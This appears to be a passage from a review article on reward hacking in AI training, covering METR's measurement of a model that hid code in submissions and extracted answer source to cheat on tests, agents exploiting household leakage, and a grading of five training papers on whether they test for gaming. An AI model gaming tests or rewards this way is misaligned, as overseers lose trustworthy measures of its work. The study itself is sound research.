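Agents took a shortcut most often, in 82.5% of runs, on a problem that works roughly like this. Suppose an agent must predict electricity use from facts such as floor area, and several rows of data come from the same household. Each household also has a fixed habit that the facts don't reveal, but the agent can estimate its effect by averaging that household's known electricity use. This shortcut works on the public test, which contains the same households, but fails on a hidden test with new ones.

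Whether this shortcut counts as cheating depends on what the predictions are for. A supplier forecasting demand from its existing customers would sensibly use their past consumption. In half of the runs, the agents' instructions were to get the lowest error, with no hint that the predictions would later have to cover new households. The sample log in those instructions lists "try target mean by group" as an experiment, which is close to the shortcut. The judges' instructions also counted ordinary optimisation towards a flawed measure as reward hacking, even if the agent did not know the measure was flawed.

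In the other half of the runs, the prompt warned agents against exploiting such overlaps. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. Some agents recognised the fault without any help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the validity of its own method in about a third of the runs in which it used a shortcut, but still submitted the result.

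### A capability estimate that depends on how cheating counts

Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

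METR detected more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
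| By leaving out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust.

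It also cautions that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more if future models cheated much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In a newer test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low score alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has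 made its newer models more honest or better at recognising a test.

### Tracing a habit back to its reward

When a finished model claims to have fixed a program but has only edited the tests, several kinds of training could have produced that behaviour. A verifier may have rewarded the model for passing the edited tests, a model judge may have accepted its confident summary, or users may have pressed thumbs-up before they ran the program. The model may also have learned the behaviour from worked examples, as some models did in *Countdown-Code*. Production models often go through several of these kinds of training, so to identify the cause, a developer would have to retrain the model with one source removed at a time, which is very expensive at full scale.

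OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models developed a harmless habit of filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later check showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

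The investigators then used the training records to compare how each reward had scored responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for sounding nerdy stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether a learned reward model, a judge or something else produced that reward.

Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, the model's mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion with the personality switched on or off. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's responses as later training examples, which reinforced the habit. Someone who tested only the finished model in its normal mode would have had no reason to suspect a reward for an optional personality.

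The method requires training records and a habit that a word search can find. Few exploits are this easy to count, yet OpenAI took months to explain this one. It first noticed the goblin references in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and that model picked up the habit too.

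## Which method papers test for gaming and which do not

Most of the researchers whose experiments appear above set out to find gaming. People who propose a new way to obtain rewards usually want to show that it makes a model better, so their papers contain evidence about gaming only if they also measured something outside the reward. Five recent papers show how much this varies:

- Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents in DreamGym, where a language model plays the website or household and decides whether the agent succeeded.
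- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used people's conversations with chatbots to train a model to suit its users, a method they call RLHI.
- Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, treated each user's next message as a comment on the reply before it. Their method is called SDPO.
- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, rewarded a recommendation chatbot for signs of engagement.
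- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, trained tutors, writing assistants and medical advisers on simulated users. Their method is called ITPO.

None of the five teams designed an experiment to detect gaming, but four scored their trained model on a measure that was not part of the reward.

### How to grade a paper

Anyone can repeat the grading with the five-grade scale from the first section:

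1. Read the paper and its appendices, including the prompts.
2. Search for words such as "hacking", "gaming", "exploit", "overoptimisation" and "held-out", and note what each passage claims or tests.
3. List every score in the results and write down what produced it.
4. Cross out any score that comes from the reward itself, or from the judge or checker that supplied the reward.
5. Give the highest grade that the remaining evidence supports.

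The grade depends on what the researchers measured, so a paper can reach grade 3 without mentioning gaming.

| Method | Source of reward | Discusses gaming | Grade | Independent measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGym | Simulated outcome | No | 3 | Success in the original environments | Simulated success rates to compare with the real ones |
| RLHI | Users' messages, mostly through a learned reward model | No | 3 | Ten human raters and outside benchmarks | Users who reward flattery |
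| SDPO | Users' follow-up messages | As a risk | 3 | Outside benchmarks | Users who try to exploit the training |
| Recommendation chatbot | Simulated user signal, through a learned reward model | As future work | 3, weakly | Accuracy of recommendations | Real users, and a satisfaction score separate from the reward |
| ITPO | Model judges and text overlap | No | 2 | None for the trained model | A different judge, or people, to score the trained model |

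The five papers are a selected sample that leans towards work on users and simulations. None of them presents a general recipe based on answer checkers, so they can't show whether papers of that kind test for gaming more thoroughly. If a paper reports no test for gaming, that doesn't mean its method is easy to game or that nobody has tested it. Meta researchers worked on three of the five papers, and a company can run tests that it never publishes.

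### A grade worked out in full

ITPO is the hardest of the five to grade. It addresses the problem that a single reward at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which of the assistant's turns earned it. Wang and colleagues train a second model to predict the final reward, then use that model to score each turn. One version, Norm-ITPO, divides the final reward among the turns according to these scores. If three turns score 0.4, 0 and 0 and the final reward is 1, the paper's settings give the turns about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

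A search of the paper's main text found no discussion of reward hacking. The paper cites Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimisation, but in a passage about how poorly existing methods of scoring each step scale to long conversations.

One model judge decides whether the tutor reached the right answer, and another marks the medical advice against a reference. BLEU scores the writing by measuring how closely a draft's wording overlaps with that of a target document. The researchers use these three measures both as the training reward and to evaluate the trained model. They also use the same simulated user in both, though for evaluation they set it to give more predictable replies. None of the evaluation is independent of the training setup, which rules out grade 3.

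Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO's turn scores agreed with 47 of these 64 choices and Norm-ITPO's with 48, compared with 16 expected by chance. The paper reaches grade 2 because it tests a reward function against human judgement but doesn't use human judgement to evaluate a trained model.

The ITPO paper barely earns its score, because the experts checked how the method divides the reward among turns but not whether the conversation deserved the reward. If the judge mistakenly rewards a conversation because of a tutor's confident but wrong solution, a perfect version of ITPO would give most of the credit to the turn with that solution. A stricter grader could reasonably require a test of the final reward and give the paper a 0.

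The prompts in the appendix contain several precautions against gaming, though the paper doesn't describe them that way:

- The program that scores the writing task first has a language model extract the document, leaving out any text that the user supplied.
- The medical model's instructions threaten a score of zero if it writes the patient's lines as well as its own.
- The medical judge marks down advice padded with general tips about diet and sleep.

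The last of these targets a weakness that Scale AI's researchers found in rubrics, which mostly rewarded responses for including things. The paper takes precautions against these tricks, but it doesn't test for them or report whether any model tried them.

The results also show why the components of a headline score matter. The reward subtracts a small amount for each token the model writes. The table gives the math-tutoring results for one of the training algorithms.

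| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole conversation | 29.06% | 1,440 | 21.82 |
| ITPO | 29.06% | 580 | 26.08 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.50% | 620 | 29.33 |

Wang and colleagues report that Norm-ITPO improved the combined score by 34.4% over the first method, but slightly more than half of that gain came from shorter replies. Plain ITPO raised the combined score by more than 4 points without making the tutor more accurate. The penalty in the table works out at about 5 points per 1,000 tokens, ten times what the paper's stated setting would produce, so it is unclear how strongly training favoured short replies.

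BLEU has a different weakness. It only compares wording, so a made-up fact lowers the score no more than a clumsy synonym does. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant was drafting an article about a partnership between cryptocurrency projects. In the published analysis, its second reply was rated best, even though that reply included an invented token, because later replies invented entire blockchains.

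### Agents trained in an imagined environment

In DreamGym, an agent chooses an action, such as clicking a link, and an "experience model" with 8 billion parameters generates a description of the resulting page. At the end, the experience model gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise. An agent could therefore earn rewards by learning which actions the experience model wrongly classifies as success.

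Chen and colleagues tested agents trained only in DreamGym on the environments it imitates: an online shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and working websites (WebArena). This is a good independent measure because a trick that fools only the experience model does not work in those environments. The table gives success rates for agents trained with GRPO.

| Environment and model | Trained in the original environment | Trained in DreamGym | DreamGym, then brief training in the original |
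|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 8B | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| WebArena, Llama 8B | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| WebArena, Qwen 7B | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

These results rule out severe gaming in the shopping tasks, where agents trained on simulated rewards did about as well as those trained on real ones. In the household tasks, DreamGym agents were 5 to 9 points behind. They may have exploited the experience model, or they may just have learned incorrect things about the household environment from it. The agents' simulated success rates would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them alongside the real ones.

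The WebArena result is weaker than the paper's text suggests. Chen and colleagues write that DreamGym agents had success rates above 30%, but their table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The test had 165 tasks, so Qwen's improvement from 6.1% to 12.7% is an increase from about 10 successes to about 21. The comparison agents also trained under poor conditions, with only four copies of the websites running at once and an official checker that misjudged some tasks.

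The researchers checked the experience model directly by having GPT-4o rate 100 of its simulated sessions for consistency, diversity, informativeness and invented facts. These ratings don't cover whether the final reward was correct.

They also prove a theorem about when progress in the simulation carries over to reality. In simplified form,

real improvement ≥ simulated improvement − 2 × (ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max × ε_P/(1 − γ)²)

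Here ε_R is the largest error in the simulated reward for any situation and action, ε_P is the largest error in predicting what happens next, R_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ discounts later rewards. Because the formula uses the largest errors, a single bad one can remove the guarantee. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can be worth more than 10. If the experience model rewards even one failure as a complete success, ε_R is 1 and the formula subtracts at least 20, which leaves no guarantee of improvement. Chen and colleagues state that both errors can be very small in practice, but don't measure either.

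DreamGym's task selection could also make an exploit spread. It generates variations of the tasks on which the agent's rewards vary most, because mixed results suggest that a task is difficult but possible. Suppose the experience model wrongly scores an unfinished purchase as a success in four of eight attempts and as a failure in the rest. The variance is 0.25, the same as for a task the agent really solves half the time, so DreamGym would generate more tasks like it. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

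### Learning from what users write next

RLHI has two versions. In one, a language model uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply, and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the other, the model writes 64 candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and training favours the highest-scoring over the lowest-scoring. The reward model's input includes a "persona", a summary of up to five preferences that a language model infers from the user's past messages.

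RLHI relies heavily on a learned reward model, even though its name refers to human interaction. The reward model filters out bad rewrites in the first version and supplies the score in the second. With filtering, the rewriting version improved win rates by about 23 points on user conversations and 18 on standard benchmarks. Without it, the improvement was only about 3 points. RLHI can therefore inherit the weaknesses of learned reward models described earlier.

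Jin and colleagues asked ten people to compare replies from the trained and original models, with 50 conversation turns each. The raters preferred the trained models in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This is evidence of improvement that doesn't come from the reward itself, so the paper gets grade 3. But the raters were judging other people's conversations, so they could not know whether the advice had worked for the original user.

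A more specific problem with the main automated test is that it may not detect a model that gains reward by agreeing with users. If someone's messages show that they like to be agreed with, the persona records this preference, and the reward model may then favour agreement. In the test, OpenAI's o3 also uses a persona to imagine how the same user would rate each reply, so it may favour agreement too. The reward and the test score would then both rise when the model agrees with the user. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat such users differently from everyone else, and a test like this one could count that as good personalisation.

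SDPO uses follow-up messages without a reward model. It computes how likely each word of the original reply would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message. Suppose a draft email begins with "Hey", which had a probability of 20%, and the user then asks for a formal tone. If the probability falls to 2% once the model has seen that request, the word gets a reward of log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely.

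The main experiment gave the model little chance to manipulate anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it on 14,000 recorded conversations between people and older GPT models, so it could not affect what those people wrote. The outside benchmarks show that training on such logs is mostly harmless, but a deployed model that learns from its own users could influence what those users write next.

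The researchers did study live learning, with simulated users. After 200 interactions, the trained model beat the original more than 95% of the time at matching a simulated user's preferred style. The language model that played the user also judged the results, and it was told to consider only style, not factual correctness. A model that became more casual and less accurate would therefore still have won.

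Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could exploit these updates to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that SDPO can't tell helpful feedback from hostile feedback. They found that irrelevant messages have almost no effect. If a user asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the rewards for the email stay close to zero. But hostile messages are usually relevant. If a user answers a warning about gambling with "stop lecturing me", the words of the warning become less likely in hindsight, and training would then suppress them.

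### A satisfaction score made from the reward

Yang and colleagues report both an independent measure and a circular one in the same table for their recommendation chatbot. They built the reward from three signals: simulated engagement, a change in the user's mood as judged by a classifier, and the similarity between the request and the recommended item. On film conversations, training raised the hit rate, which measures how often a suitable item appears among the top five recommendations, from 42.3% to 56.0%. The reward doesn't include the hit rate, so the paper reaches grade 3.

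The paper reports a 17.1% gain in satisfaction, but it calculates satisfaction from engagement and mood, two of the signals the model was trained to raise. The model could therefore have achieved this gain by gaming the reward. The paper leaves reward hacking to future work.

The paper is unreliable in other ways. The text gives an average improvement in hit rate of 13.5 points, but the table implies 14.3. The abstract becomes meaningless text where it should name the comparison method. The grade reflects the kind of evidence reported, but that evidence deserves little weight.

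### Grades across the four sources

Besides the five papers, the next table includes the studies from earlier sections that already have a grade, along with the reports from Meta and Cursor. Meta's trial of heart reactions gets grade 2 for its backtest, since the trial had no independent measure of the trained chatbots. Cursor's report gets grade 1 because the company doesn't say whether its published measures were separate from the reward.

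| Source | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | – | HARVE | Wen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| Checkers, judges and rubrics | – | Zhao and colleagues; ITPO | – | Khalifa and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Scale AI's rubric study |
| Simulated outcomes | – | – | RLHS; El and Zou; DreamGym | LOGIGEN |
| User signals | Cursor | Meta's heart reactions | Liu, Zhang and Choi; RLHI; SDPO; recommendation chatbot | Williams and colleagues |

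The row for checkers understates the evidence because several training experiments with independent measures, including Zhang's, were not graded earlier. Even so, nearly all the grade 4 work here comes from researchers who were studying gaming or the faults of a reward. The exception is LOGIGEN, a new training method whose developers also made their simulator easier to exploit and measured the effect.

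Existing surveys only partly replace reading the papers. Gupta and Joshi's review covers verifiers. The 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues includes methods based on user signals, such as CausalRM, which learns from user feedback, and RLVER, which uses a simulated user's emotions. A survey entry can show that a method exists, but the grade depends on details that are often in a paper's appendix, such as which model judged the final test.

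### Do benchmark gains already rule out gaming?

A developer might argue that separate tests for gaming are unnecessary because a model that is trained on a reward and also improves on respected benchmarks not used in training must have learned something useful from the reward.

Good results on an outside test are a good argument against exploits that work on every prompt. Huang and colleagues' model learned to answer maths problems with a single symbol, and Zhao and colleagues' model learned to write only "Thought Process:". A model with either habit would fail an ordinary benchmark. The argument is strongest for DreamGym, because its outside test measures the goal itself, which is whether the agent completes the task on the real website.

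Benchmark results are much weaker evidence when they depend on another model's opinion. AlpacaEval 2.0, which both RLHI and SDPO use, has a GPT-4 model compare a model's answers with reference answers. The reward-model version of RLHI raised Llama 8B's length-corrected win rate on this benchmark from 20.9% to 77.9%. On real users' requests, with o3 as the judge, the same model's win rate against ChatGPT's original replies rose only from 32.5% to 51.3%. The two tests use different questions and opponents, so the gains needn't match, but such a large difference should make readers cautious about treating the higher figure as a measure of general ability.

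Length may explain part of the AlpacaEval result. Correcting for length lowered the model's win rate from 83.4% to 77.9%, which suggests that its answers were longer than the reference answers. When Jin and colleagues trained without personas, however, the correction raised the win rate from 73.3% to 77.0%. The correction adjusts only for length, so a confident tone or attractive formatting could still raise scores from both the reward model and the judge.

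A method can also improve a model's results on one benchmark and worsen them on another. SDPO raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.2 points but lowered its score on difficult maths and coding prompts from 9.0 to 7.8. This small decline could have causes other than gaming, but the AlpacaEval result alone would not have shown it.

Benchmarks can also miss narrow exploits. Williams and colleagues' models encouraged harmful behaviour in a few vulnerable users but scored normally on standard safety tests.

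A benchmark score also applies only to the version of the model that the researchers chose to test. Jin and colleagues stopped some training runs early, based on a validation set. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the gains would have lasted through longer training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gains did not last when training continued.
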